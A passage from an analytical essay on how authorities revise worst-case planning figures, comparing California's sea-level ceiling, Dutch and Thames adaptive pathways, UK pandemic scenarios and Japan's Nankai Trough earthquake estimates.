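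A shorter interval would not necessarily have helped. On a three-year cycle, the council would have reissued the ceiling in March 2021, five months before the IPCC report, and probably kept H++. The next edition would have come in March 2024, only three months before the actual one. The council could have saved more time by acting on its promise to update sooner when the science moved quickly. It could also have published a short notice in 2021 or 2022 withdrawing H++ while the task force worked on a replacement.

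The schedule still served its main purpose, and it did more to correct the error than to prolong it. About six years after adopting its most alarming number, the council reviewed it and publicly said it was too high. The British sea-level ceiling, which has no fixed revision interval, has stood since 2009. We cannot know whether California would have acted as soon without its five-year commitment, since the new federal scenarios also gave it a reason to revise, but the commitment required officials to return to the subject.

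The commitment has since loosened. In 2018 the council promised updates "at least every five years", and in 2024 "approximately every five years". The flexibility may be realistic, given how long consultation takes, but it makes a late edition harder to challenge. The council also expects to rely on new reports from the IPCC and federal agencies, which it hopes will arrive every five years. If those reports are late, California may have to choose between meeting its deadline with old science and missing it again.

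## The case for revising when an agreed signal appears

California's council promised to revise its sea-level figures early if the science advanced quickly, but it never specified which findings would qualify. Researchers on adaptive planning want the issuing authority to name such findings in advance. The ceiling then stands until one appears, whether that takes two years or thirty, and users know what would change the figure they are building to.

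In 2001 Warren Walker and colleagues described plans in which planners watch for signs of failure and prepare repairs beforehand. In 2013 Ranger and colleagues asked whether a warning would come early enough, given how fast conditions change and how long the response takes. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen turned these ideas into a procedure for the Dutch government's flood and water programme (*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, 2018).

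### How an adaptive pathway works

An adaptive pathway is a sequence of measures in which each one takes over before the last stops working. Planners list the options, such as raising a barrier, replacing it or damming the estuary, and work out the sea level at which each would fail. They then estimate the lead time for the next measure, including studies, permits and construction. They subtract that lead time from the expected date of failure to find the latest safe moment to decide. Finally, they choose an observation that should appear before that moment.

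Suppose a barrier will fail once the sea has risen 1.0 metre from today's level, a replacement takes 20 years, and the sea is rising by 10 mm a year. The barrier has 100 years left, so work on its replacement must start by year 80, when the sea will have risen 0.8 metres. In general:

trigger level = failure level − (rate of rise × lead time)

If analysts need ten years of readings to be sure of what they are seeing, the warning has to come at 0.7 metres.

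A trigger level is more useful than a date because nobody has to agree on when the sea will reach it. If the rise stays slow, the decision comes later. But the formula still contains a rate, and its result is sensitive to that rate.

| Lead time | Rise of 10 mm a year | 20 mm a year | 30 mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.8 m | 0.6 m | 0.4 m |
| 45 years | 0.55 m | 0.1 m | Already too late |

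Both lead times are realistic. *Uncertain Accelerated Sea-Level Rise, Potential Consequences, and Adaptive Strategies in The Netherlands* (van Alphen, Haasnoot and Diermanse, 2022) reports that a Dutch programme to give rivers more room took 20 years, and the Delta Works, the dams and barriers that followed the 1953 flood, took 45. At 30 mm a year, the sea would rise 1.35 metres during a project as long as the Delta Works. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that waiting for a signal is sometimes too risky and that planners must then decide without one.

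The ceiling sets the fastest rate that planners prepare for. If that rate is 20 mm a year, they should start replacing the barrier at 0.6 metres instead of 0.8. If the sea later rises faster than that, the ceiling needs review. New science can also prompt a review, so Haasnoot and colleagues include official projections for 2050, 2100 and 2200 among the things to monitor, alongside measurements of the sea.

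### Noisy measurements and late warnings

A good trigger is measurable, comes early and rarely gives a false alarm. It also has to be convincing to the people who must act on it and reach a body with the power to act. These requirements often conflict. Flood damage, for instance, is convincing, but serious floods are too rare to reveal a trend in time.

The Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam, shows why it is difficult to choose a trigger. Its designers expected it to close about once in ten years. Van Alphen and colleagues estimate that it may close three times a year with 1 metre of sea-level rise, and 30 times a year with 1.5 metres. If the authority chose two closures in a decade as its trigger, and storms strike at random, about one decade in four would reach that number even if the sea had not risen. A trigger of ten closures in a decade would almost never give a false alarm,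 but much of the rise might have happened before it was reached.

Sea level itself is easier to track, though a trend can take years to show in local readings. Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma (2019), the Dutch programme's standing group of experts, reported that the global average was rising by about 4 mm a year, while the rise on the Dutch coast was still about 2 mm a year, with no visible acceleration. Wind, air pressure and tides push the yearly readings up and down. When researchers at TU Delft removed those effects from the records of eight tidal stations, they found a rise of 2.7 mm a year since the mid-1990s. Whether a trigger is reached therefore depends on the method of analysis as well as on the gauge.

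Haasnoot and colleagues tested how long it might take to detect a signal by generating artificial weather records for a world 4°C warmer by 2100. In half of the records, a standard statistical test detected worsening summer drought only between about 2025 and 2035. A trend in average summer river flow took roughly a decade longer to detect.

They suggest grading signals by how easily chance could produce them. A trend that chance would produce less than 5% of the time is strong, and one that it would produce up to 25% of the time is weak. A weak signal may justify research, while a large flood defence usually needs a strong one, unless construction takes so long that waiting is more dangerous. This considerably strengthens the case for using triggers to revise a ceiling. A review costs far less than a barrier, so an authority can afford to start a review on a weak signal and accept some false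 alarms.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 Plan

The best-known British pathway covers the tidal Thames, where the Environment Agency's plan benefits 1.42 million people. The agency published the plan in 2012, and scientists first made the H++ scenario for it. The agency tracks ten indicators, from sea level and river flows to people and property, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). It reviews them every five years and must update the whole plan "at least every 10 years", according to its *Aims and objectives*.

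The five-yearly check gives an early indication of whether anything needs changing. The Environment Agency completed the first in 2016. The next, in 2021, began the first full review. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* reports that it found sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over the past few decades and climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster. An economic review followed, and the agency published the updated plan in April 2023.

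According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, defences upstream of the Thames Barrier now need upgrading by 2050 instead of 2065. The deadline for deciding how to replace or improve the barrier moved from 2050 to 2040, and the chosen option must be working by 2070. In 2012 the agency favoured either upgrading the present barrier or building another at Long Reach. In its review, the agency found that the costs and benefits of all the options had moved much closer together, so it kept every option open and will reassess them by 2030.

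The agency attributes the 2040 deadline to the time needed for planning and approval, rather than to an indicator reaching a set value. It also raised the planning time for downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. In the worked example, lengthening the lead time from 20 to 30 years would lower the trigger from 0.8 to 0.7 metres even if the sea level stayed the same, so tide gauges would not detect the change. The Thames plan is good evidence for pathways, but its most important corrections came from a scheduled review.

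### The Dutch Signal Group

The Netherlands monitors continuously for signals. Its Delta Programme, which began in 2010, prepares the country for floods and droughts and reviews its strategies every six years. The strategies rest on climate scenarios from the national weather institute, KNMI, most recently issued in 2014 and 2023. Between these updates, the Signal Group (Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma) advises the programme's head, the Delta Commissioner, on developments that may require a change of plan. *Resultaten externe evaluatie Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma en aanbevelingen voor vervolg* (Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk, 2022) quotes the rule for changing strategies, which translates as "yearly if we must, six-yearly if we can".

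The group's most important signal came from the same 2016 paper on collapsing ice cliffs that led California to adopt H++. At the time, the Dutch strategies allowed for a rise of 0.3 to 1.0 metres by 2100. The Delta Programme's *Sea level rising more rapidly* (2016) called for the findings to be taken seriously, but for the IPCC to turn them into a forecast first. In 2017 the Signal Group advised the commissioner to pay more attention to faster sea-level rise, and he ordered a study of the consequences. The study found that the existing strategies seemed adequate until at least 2050, according to the Delta Programme's *What is the situation regarding the rising sea level*.

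The infrastructure ministry strongly doubted that such a weak signal justified research into changing its decisions, but in 2019 it joined the commissioner in starting a larger research programme on sea-level rise. The results are due to inform the current six-yearly review, and in May 2026 the Dutch network of flood-safety experts (ENW) advised the ministry on the final report in *Eindrapport Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026). The signal led to nine years of research, but in 2018 Haasnoot and colleagues reported that it had not changed how the programme carried out its plan. Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk add that the group may not deserve all the credit, since some of their interviewees thought the research was already on its way.

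This cautious response compares well with California's, because the Dutch had no figure like H++ to withdraw when the ice-sheet researchers revised their model. They could wait because their defences had decades of headroom, but waiting still carried a risk. Van Alphen and colleagues estimate that €600 billion of investment will go into the country's flood-prone areas by 2050, mostly in projects that will last 50 to 100 years. Some of those projects will have gone ahead before the research was finished.

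A much higher sea also remains possible. Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma (2024) cites a maximum sea level rise of 2.5 metres on the Dutch coast by 2100, a figure KNMI experts gave for very high emissions with rapid ice loss.

### Arguing a trigger away

Officials can dispute a signal more easily if nobody has set a threshold for it in advance. The Delta Programme mostly defined its signals as a visible trend or a change in frequency, without a threshold. In 2019 the IPCC raised the top of its likely range for global sea-level rise by 2100, under high emissions, from 1.0 to 1.1 metres. The Signal Group replied that this confirmed its earlier signals and required no further action. That was reasonable, because the six-yearly review and the research programme had both begun. But if neither had begun, no rule would have required anyone to start either.

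In 2024, the group found that the Rhine's average summer flow already seemed to be falling below the likely range that a dry climate scenario gave for 2050. It recommended investigating whether the scenarios needed adjusting and whether people taking more water from the river had caused part of the decline. Both questions are sensible, but an official who wanted to avoid a revision could delay it for years by continuing to investigate them.

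Officials would have less reason to resist a trigger if it obliged them only to hold a review and publish an answer by a set date. They could then admit that the sea had passed 0.8 metres, or that a river had fallen below its range, without committing to a higher ceiling, because the review might still find that the old figure was right.

Somebody also has to monitor the signals. Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk found that the Signal Group had not systematically monitored the indicators the programme announced in 2018. Its members did much of the work on top of their normal jobs, and two-thirds of the 152 people who answered a survey of the Dutch water-planning community did not know the group. Petersen has chaired the group since January 2024, and it now also covers social and economic developments.

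### Mechanisms nobody has discovered

Before 2016, a committee choosing sea-level triggers would have had little reason to include collapsing ice cliffs. The Delta Programme said the processes in the 2016 paper had "previously not been recognised". A tide gauge would not have helped either, because the collapse existed only in a model. Haasnoot and colleagues concede that "not all signals can be known" and want planners to consider what is imaginable as well as what is probable.

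An authority can solve part of the problem with a broad trigger, by promising a review whenever a credible new projection exceeds its ceiling, whatever the cause. The Signal Group picked up the ice-cliff research within about a year in roughly this way, by following new studies as well as measurements. But a broad trigger gives no protection against a mechanism that appears in the real world before scientists have discovered it and published their findings.

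Planners may understand how a change could happen and still have no useful signal to watch for. The Atlantic current system that carries warm water towards Europe could collapse, which would cool the Netherlands by about half a degree per decade and further raise the sea level there. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would occur before 2100. A 2023 Danish study estimated that a collapse would occur between 2025 and 2095, although other specialists criticised it heavily. Planners can monitor the current, but they do not know what reading would leave them enough time to respond. The Signal Group recommends monitoring it more closely and including a collapse in the next set of scenarios.

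### Triggers with a longest permitted interval

Supporters of triggers answer these difficulties by adding a deadline. A named observation can start a review at any time, but if none appears, the authority must still hold a review after a fixed number of years. The Thames plan's ten-year limit and the Dutch six-year cycle both work this way. The scheduled review covers what the list of triggers leaves out, such as a new mechanism, a longer lead time or an indicator nobody has been measuring.

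An agreed signal can start a review before the next scheduled one. Some of the people Haasnoot and colleagues consulted in the Netherlands asked why the country needed signals, since it already updated its plans every six years. But if California had promised to review H++ when the IPCC expressed low confidence in the ice-cliff process behind it, the panel's 2021 report would have triggered that review without waiting for the five-year deadline.

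The British and Dutch records support the combination more than they support triggers alone, because neither country has yet shown that a trigger can force an unwilling authority to reissue a ceiling early.

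## The case for replacing the single ceiling with a set of scenarios

Supporters of scenario sets think that having only one ceiling is a bigger problem than when it is revised. A health service that plans for a single worst-case pandemic will buy what that pandemic requires, and updating the estimated death toll every year won't prepare it for a disease that spreads differently. Supporters want the issuing authority to publish several extreme scenarios that call for different responses, so that users can test their plans against each.

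A single ceiling cannot cover some dangers. Arnell and colleagues describe six storylines for the British climate. In one, the world warms by well over 4°C by 2100. In another, the Atlantic current system collapses, and by 2050 Britain is 5 to 6°C colder than it would otherwise have been, with 25 to 35% less summer rain. In a third, a huge volcanic eruption cools the country by up to 2.5°C, with effects that fade over five years. A power company that planned only for a "highest plausible temperature" would be ready for the first but badly exposed to the other two.

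The list can still be short. The team rejected several candidates, including an abrupt change in the South Asian monsoon, because their direct effects on Britain were small or fell within the range of an existing storyline.

### Two diseases in the national risk assessment

British pandemic planning is the main evidence for this view. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, lists reliance on a single scenario as the first of five major flaws in the country's risk assessment. From 2005 until just before Covid-19, officials ranked pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the UK. Because there had been three pandemics in the twentieth century, their briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, put the chance of one at 3% a year, which works out at about 14% over five years.

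The assessments also included a far smaller worst case for a new infectious disease other than influenza. "Casualties" here means people whom the disease harms but does not kill.

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | New infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population as casualties | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; half the population as casualties | 101 to 1,000 deaths; 2,000 to 10,000 casualties |
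| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; half the population as casualties | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |

Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, over 1,000 times the 2019 worst-case figure for a new disease and roughly a quarter of the figure for influenza. The influenza ceiling was high enough to cover the number of deaths, but it described a different disease. The scenario that allowed for a coronavirus was for an outbreak too small to be a pandemic.

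The smaller scenario came from the 2002 to 2003 outbreak of SARS, which was also caused by a coronavirus. In 2013 an expert committee advised the health department that such an event was likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department used SARS as its only model anyway, which Hallett calls a significant error.

The two sets of figures also rest on opposite assumptions about the response. Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect was hard to predict, but in the 2019 scenario for a new disease they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Part of the 4,100-fold gap between the two death tolls therefore reflects this difference. The comparison with Covid-19 has the same problem, since its death toll would have been closer to the influenza figure without lockdowns and vaccines.

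Hancock told the inquiry that planners had assumed large numbers of people would fall ill and had not considered how to prevent it. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, agreed that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but he also wanted a practical plan for when everything else fails. A set of scenarios can meet both concerns by including the same virus twice, once with controls that work and once with controls that don't.

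Frequent revision did not expose the gap. Officials reissued the domestic risk assessment every year from 2006 to 2014, then again in 2016 and 2019. Its figure for influenza deaths rose by 9% between 2014 and 2019, and its figure for deaths from a new disease was the same in 2019 as in 2014. Each review updated the scenarios already on the list, and more frequent reviews would probably have done the same.

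This is weaker evidence for scenario sets than it appears, because Britain already had two scenarios, and a set with the wrong scenarios can mislead planners as badly as a single number can. Hallett accepts that it was rational to include both a flu pandemic and a smaller outbreak like SARS. The mistake was to leave out a coronavirus pandemic, which SARS and the later MERS outbreaks had made foreseeable.

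### How a scenario gets into the National Risk Register

The Cabinet Office combines the departments' reviewed scenarios in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register.

Before Covid-19, officials included a scenario only if it was likely enough and represented the consequences of the wider group of risks around it. In 2014 and 2016, they excluded anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance in the next five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. In 2019 the limit was 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years. A coronavirus pandemic would very likely have met both limits, since SARS and MERS had appeared within about a decade of each other. Officials left it out because they assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic.

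Until 2019, one classified assessment covered domestic emergencies over five years and another covered wider security risks over 20. The Cabinet Office merged them that year and issued another full edition in 2022. It now updates individual risks several times a year, when the risk changes or new evidence arrives, rather than waiting for a full edition.

The public register has been updated less regularly. It first appeared in 2008, and new editions followed in 2010, 2012, 2013, 2015, 2017, 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026. Government departments and local emergency planners can use the classified version, but most companies and charities have only the public one. If a department rewrites a scenario a month after the register is published, those organisations may not find out for a year or more.

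### The inquiry's recommendation and the government's reply

In Recommendation 3, Hallett asks the UK government and the devolved administrations to stop relying on single worst cases and to assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. She also wants them to consider prevention, the combined effects of several risks, long-term dangers, the impact on vulnerable people and the country's capacity to respond. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland should each have an assessment that reflects their own circumstances.

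Much of this was old advice. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, warned that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. The Royal Academy of Engineering told the government in 2021 to generate a range of scenarios for every risk.

Officials argued against multiple scenarios because of the resources they would require. Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, from 2016 to 2020. She told the inquiry that the unit "did not realistically have the capacity" to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. Because the country could not plan for everything, she thought the assessment should identify the capabilities it needed, which officials would then adapt to whatever happened.

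Capabilities have to suit more than one emergency, although every extra scenario needs evidence, an owner and regular review. A health service that has prepared only for influenza may have no large system for testing people and tracing their contacts to adapt for another disease. Hallett found that planners had given too little thought to the skills, infrastructure and technology that another kind of pandemic might require.

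The UK Government (2025) replied in January 2025 that planning should not rest on one worst case alone. It said that its guidance already required departments to generate several scenarios, and that the classified assessment listed versions of a risk separately if they needed significantly different plans. It promised to make these variations more prominent. But it kept a single reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general emergency capabilities, so the scenarios would supplement the ceiling rather than replace it.

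The most useful change may be in the health department's own plans. The department is preparing a response plan for respiratory diseases first, and will follow it with plans for diseases that spread by mouth, through blood or sex, by contact, or through carriers such as insects. These five plans cover many possible diseases, known and unknown, because the route of transmission largely determines the response needed. This partly answers Hammond's objection about cost.

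The government also promised to try out, by 2026, a way of assessing risks more by how prepared the country is for them and less by how likely they are. That would suit a set of scenarios better than the old ranking did, since the most likely pandemic is not always the one the country is least prepared for.

### H++ from the Thames to 2025

Nobody disputed which hazard the British sea-level ceiling should describe, but it gave planners a height for only one year and little idea of how the sea would reach that height.

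H++ began in the planning for the Thames Estuary. An early version allowed for the highest water levels to rise by 4.2 metres. Planners later reduced that, although accounts differ on the new figure. In 2009 the national climate projections gave H++ as a range of 0.93 to 1.9 metres by 2100, and the top of that range became the ceiling that English developers use. The drop from 4.2 to 1.9 metres does not by itself show a dramatic change in scientific opinion, because the earlier figure includes storm surge as well as the rise in average sea level, while the 2009 range covers only the average.

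The figure then stood for 16 years, even though scientists extended the national projections to 2300 during that time. The Met Office's *UK sea level projections to 2300* describes these projections as exploratory, warns that a substantially larger rise is possible, and refers the most cautious users back to H++. A decade after its publication, the 2009 ceiling was still the official figure for anyone concerned about the collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet.

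In the meantime, California adopted its own, much higher H++ and later withdrew it. The British figure of 1.9 metres reflected neither change, yet it ended up close to California's 2024 ceiling of 2.0 metres. This was more luck than good maintenance, because nobody had used the intervening research to check the British figure.

### A screening storyline, a library and a game

In November 2025 Weeks and colleagues published a three-part proposal to replace the single ceiling. Planners first test a decision against one extreme storyline, which the team calls the screening storyline. They then compare ways of adapting, and the cost of the damage, across a wider library of plausible storylines. Finally, they do an exercise to help them think about decisions over a very long period.

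As users had asked, all the storylines run continuously to 2300 and give figures for particular places and for the speed of the rise. An engineer who knows only that the sea could be 1.9 metres higher in 2100 cannot tell whether most of the rise comes early, when there is little time to build, or in the last 20 years.

A storyline also has to make physical sense as a whole. To build the library's storylines, scientists started with large collections of simulated futures, the largest with 450,000 members. For each storyline, they kept the futures within 1% of a chosen global rise, then selected the one that best matched the separate contributions from Antarctica, Greenland, glaciers, warming seawater and water stored on land.

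It matters to Britain which ice sheet melts, because ice lost from Greenland hardly raises the sea around the UK, while ice lost from Antarctica raises it a great deal. In one extreme storyline, the global average rises by 10.4 metres by 2300, but the sea at the UK's capital cities rises by only about 8 to 9 metres. In another, more than three-quarters of the extra water comes from Antarctica, and the sea at the capitals rises by at least the global average of 16.3 metres. A planner who added together the highest figure for each ice sheet could end up with a scenario that no simulation produced.

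The exercise is a game. Sidik's *A new way for coastal planners to explore the costs* describes a trial workshop for consultants, coastal risk specialists and climate advisers. The organisers gave them an imaginary British coastal city and revealed the sea-level rise in steps, through this century and beyond. At each step the players had to deal with the consequences of their earlier decisions. If they had approved houses behind a low wall, they had to protect the houses or move the residents.

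The researchers report that the players gained a deep understanding of the consequences of their choices. The result is promising, but it comes from one workshop about a fictional city and does not show that a real council would choose differently after playing.

### Whether the ceiling went up

In the screening storyline, the sea at every UK capital rises by more than 1 metre by 2100, 4 metres by 2150, 9 metres by 2200 and 15 metres by 2300. The 1.9 metre figure is for 2100, so it is directly comparable only with the first of these, not with the much larger figures for later years.

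For 2100 the ceiling probably changed little and may have fallen. The team gives its thresholds in whole metres, so a rise of "more than 1 metre" at every capital suggests that at least one capital stays below 2 metres. The library's most extreme storyline, H2, is lower than the old ceiling in 2100. Unda's *Sea Level Rise and Planning*, a guide from a British consultancy, puts H2 at 1.2 to 1.5 metres in 2100 and 16.5 to 17.5 metres in 2300. The increase comes after 2100, a period for which the old H++ had no figure.

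Arnell and colleagues would set the ceiling for 2100 higher, at 2.0 to 2.2 metres of sea-level rise around the UK. Their figures and H2 both draw on the IPCC's high-end projections, and they differ partly because Arnell's team used the 95th percentile and H2 is based on a lower one. A storyline comes without a probability, but scientists may still have chosen a percentile to produce it. Publishing several storylines makes such choices easier to see, though it does not remove them.

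The speed of sea-level rise may matter more to planners than the height. In the screening storyline, the sea rises by over 100 mm a year at its fastest. At that rate it would rise 2 metres during a 20-year construction project, and 4.5 metres during one as long as the Dutch Delta Works. An engineer who looked only at 2100 would see a ceiling much like the old one and miss the period when building a new defence in time becomes almost impossible.

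### Choosing the convenient storyline

One objection to a set of scenarios is that users will choose the one that suits them. A developer given five official scenarios can plan for the mildest and claim to have followed the guidance. With a single ceiling, the developer at least has to meet it or explain why not.

Something similar happens when people summarise a set for the public. In 2026, scientists used five storylines to study coastal flooding in the UK to 2300. AlphaGalileo's *Urgent cuts to global greenhouse gas emissions needed*, a press release about the study, highlights a sea-level rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100 and 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300. Those figures closely match the storyline for current emissions pledges, a reasonable one to put first. But a reader who stopped there would not learn that the rise by 2300 is about ten times as large in the most extreme storyline.

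Some readers will make the opposite mistake and treat the worst scenario in a set as a forecast, as Hine feared they would with a single worst case. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study modelling impact of sea-level rise*, Joanne Williams of the National Oceanography Centre urged care in presenting the study because it included high-end storylines.

The order of the steps in the British sea-level framework addresses part of the objection. Suppose a water company wants a sewage works to operate until 2150 on a site that is safe up to 2.5 metres of sea-level rise. Everyone must first use the same screening storyline, in which the sea rises by more than 4 metres by 2150, so the site fails. The company cannot pass the screening by choosing a milder scenario from the library.

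The company uses the library to decide what to do about the failure. A wall that protected the site up to 3.5 metres might cost £40 million, while buying land further inland for a possible move might cost £5 million. In the mildest storylines the sea never threatens the works, and the company has wasted whatever it spent. In the screening storyline the wall becomes too low before 2150, and the company needs the land. Buying the land looks like the better choice, even without agreement on the odds of each future. The company could not have compared the options properly using only the screening storyline, because it leaves out the chance that neither is necessary.

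The company could still cheat at this second stage by giving the mild scenarios most of the weight when it adds up the costs. A regulator can make that harder by naming the scenarios every applicant must use and requiring the results for each one. It could also let an independent reviewer add a scenario that looks likely to make the plan fail. The applicant then has much less freedom to choose, but the regulator needs enough staff to check several sets of results instead of one.

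England has not yet tried planning with a set of scenarios. The Environment Agency helped to develop the framework, but Weeks and colleagues state that their paper does not represent the agency's position. According to Sidik, official guidance still used 1.9 metres by 2100 when the paper came out. Unda's guide, which covers the 2026 flooding study, gives the same figure. Developers therefore still work to a single figure that covers the period only up to 2100.

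## Whether ceilings move in a predictable direction

English developers plan for 1.9 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, and nobody has told them whether the next official figure will be higher or lower. If a higher figure were a safe bet, the issuing authority should have published a larger number in the first place, and developers should already be planning for more than 1.9 metres. Many people would bet on higher because the revisions that make the news tend to follow a disaster or an alarming study.

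### What a well-calibrated estimate does

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Suppose the council of the town below the mountain lake is well calibrated and thinks there is a 30% chance that the ridge contains melting ice. The council orders a radar survey, which detects ice in 80% of the ridges that have it and gives a false alarm in 10% of those that don't.

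Among 100 ridges like this one, 30 have ice, and the survey detects it in 24 of them. The other 70 are solid, but the survey gives a false alarm in 7. An alarm would raise the council's estimate to 24 in 31, or 77%, and a clear result would lower it to 6 in 69, or about 9%.

The council can predict that its estimate will probably fall, since 69 of the 100 surveys come back clear. But the possible rise is more than twice as large as the possible fall, and the two cancel out:

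(31% × 77%) + (69% × 9%) ≈ 30%

If the council expected the average result to be higher than 30%, it should already believe the higher number. So if estimates rise on average over many reviews, the earlier ones were probably too low.

Merely counting rises and falls can mislead, because for a rare danger a well-calibrated authority will record many small falls and an occasional large rise. Few ceilings have been reviewed often enough to reveal a bias. Even if rises and falls were equally likely, three successive revisions would all be rises one time in eight.

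The test also works only if the question stays the same. Science Japan, a news site, reports that in January 2025 Japan's Earthquake Research Committee raised the 30-year probability of a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench off the Pacific coast, from "70-80%" to about 80%. It did so because more time had passed without such an earthquake. The rise was predictable, but it does not show that the earlier figure was biased, because the two figures cover different 30-year periods.

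### Ceilings set by the worst known mechanism

Many ceilings are not probabilities. The town's 4-metre ceiling is the depth of the worst flood anyone has thought of, and such a figure can drift upward even if everyone involved is well calibrated.

Suppose the next-worst danger is a river flood 3 metres deep. Over the coming decade there is a 10% chance that geologists will discover an unstable slope above the lake, which could send a 6-metre wave through the town. There is also a 5% chance that they will prove the ridge solid, which would leave the river flood as the worst case. Ignoring the small chance of both, the expected change is:

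(10% × 2 metres) − (5% × 1 metre) = +0.15 metres

In most decades the ceiling does not change. It rises only if someone finds a mechanism worse than the current worst one, and falls only if that worst one is refuted. Discovering a 3.5-metre flood or disproving the 3-metre one would therefore leave it where it is. The American rainfall ceiling also tends to rise.

Ceilings need not always drift upward. If geologists had already searched every slope and were now testing the ridge, they would be more likely to refute a suspected hazard than to discover a new one. Ceilings should therefore rise more often in a young field with many unexplored mechanisms than in a mature one.

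### Learning that leads away from the truth

Calibration guarantees only that estimates are right on average. In a particular case, new evidence can move experts further from the truth, which Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster called "negative learning" in a 2008 paper of that name. In one of their examples, improved chemistry led scientists in the early 1980s to lower their estimates of how much ozone industrial gases would destroy. In 1985 researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, which the models had not predicted.

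Negative learning, in which new evidence moves estimates further from the truth, is hard to recognise while it is happening. California raised its sea-level ceiling after one study of collapsing ice cliffs and lowered it after a later one. Which revision was the mistake depends on whether the cliffs collapse early or prove stable. An authority that waits for more evidence before acting cannot assume the next study will bring it closer to the right answer.

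Scientists may also consistently understate bad outcomes. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate scientists tend to do this. They found that official assessments had underpredicted several effects of warming and overpredicted less often. They suggested that scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism make researchers wary of dramatic claims.

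This evidence is about scientists' predictions, and ceilings may move differently. Officials may add an excessive ceiling to compensate for a cautious forecast, as California's council did with H++.

### Japan's Nankai Trough estimate

In 2003 the Japanese government estimated that a Nankai Trough earthquake could kill 24,700 people. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 killed about 19,000 in the Tohoku region, further north. In August 2012 the government raised its Nankai estimate to 323,000 deaths, 13 times the old one, according to The Japan Times' *Nankai quake projected toll radically raised* (2012).

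Some of this increase came from new evidence about how large an earthquake could be. The 2003 scenario assumed a magnitude of 8.7 (Carrier Management, 2013), and the later one assumes about 9. But the government also changed what it was estimating. Kochi Prefecture (2025), on the exposed coast, explains that after 2011 the government decided to plan for the largest class of earthquake and tsunami, taking every possibility into account. The two death tolls alone do not show how much each change contributed to the rise.

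Some places were partway through their preparations when the estimate was revised. The Japan Times' *Threat of monster tsunami poses ominous possibilities* (2012) reports that one town had just finished a 20-metre evacuation tower designed around the previous estimate of a 10-metre tsunami. The town's mayor said the town might now have to consider moving homes to higher ground. The government's disaster council stressed that the worst case was unlikely and that it had deliberately chosen extreme conditions.

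In March 2025, the Central Disaster Management Council revised the estimated death toll from a Nankai Trough earthquake to 298,000. It kept the same model of the fault because it found no new evidence that required a different one. The council's briefing slides, *南海トラフ巨大地震対策検討ワーキンググループ 報告書 説明資料* (2025), compare the new figures with those in the government's 2014 plan, which put the toll slightly higher than the 2012 estimate.

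| Worst-case figure | 2014 plan | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All direct deaths | 332,000 | 298,000 | −10% |
| Deaths from collapsing buildings | 93,000 | 73,000 | −22% |
| Deaths from the tsunami | 229,000 | 215,000 | −6% |
| Buildings the tsunami destroys | 146,000 | 188,000 | +29% |
| People displaced | 9.5 million | 12.3 million | +29% |
| Damage to property and infrastructure | ¥169.5 trillion | ¥224.9 trillion | +33% |

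Better protection lowered the projected death toll. The share of Japanese homes that meet earthquake standards rose from 79% in 2008 to 90% in 2023, and towns built sea walls and evacuation facilities. Surveyors also replaced elevations estimated from contour maps with laser measurements, which enlarged the projected area under at least 30 centimetres of water by 30%. The old estimate had therefore understated the flooding, and the projected toll would probably have risen without the new protection. The projected cost of damage rose partly because building materials became more expensive.

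The toll also depends heavily on how many people evacuate immediately. The 298,000 figure assumes that only 20% do. If people evacuate at the rates they gave in a 2023 survey, estimated tsunami deaths fall from 215,000 to 129,000, according to the Central Disaster Management Council's *南海トラフ巨大地震 最大クラス地震における被害想定について* (2025).

This assumption can reverse the apparent direction of a revision. *南海トラフ地震防災対策推進基本計画フォローアップ結果（概要）*, the Cabinet Office's 2019 progress report on the Japanese plan, used survey answers on evacuation and put the toll at about 242,000. The 2025 figure is 23% higher, but putting the 2023 survey's rates into the new estimate gives about 212,000, which is 12% lower than the 2019 toll.

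Miyazaki, another exposed prefecture, lowered its worst case from 35,000 deaths in 2013 to 11,000 in February 2026. It also raised the assumed rate of early evacuation from 20% to 59.3%. Miyazaki Prefecture's *南海トラフ巨大地震等に係る被害想定見直し概要* (2026) also gives a toll of 21,000 at the old rate. About 10,000 of the 24,000 reduction therefore depends on people evacuating as promptly as they now expect to, which may be a fair forecast but is a generous assumption for a worst case.

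The government had also measured its own success by the ceiling. Its 2014 plan aimed to cut the toll by about 80% in ten years, which gave officials a reason to prefer favourable assumptions. To its credit, the council kept the 20% evacuation rate in its headline figure, which missed the target by a wide margin. It also asked the public not to fixate on whether the numbers had gone up or down.

### The retirement of RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5

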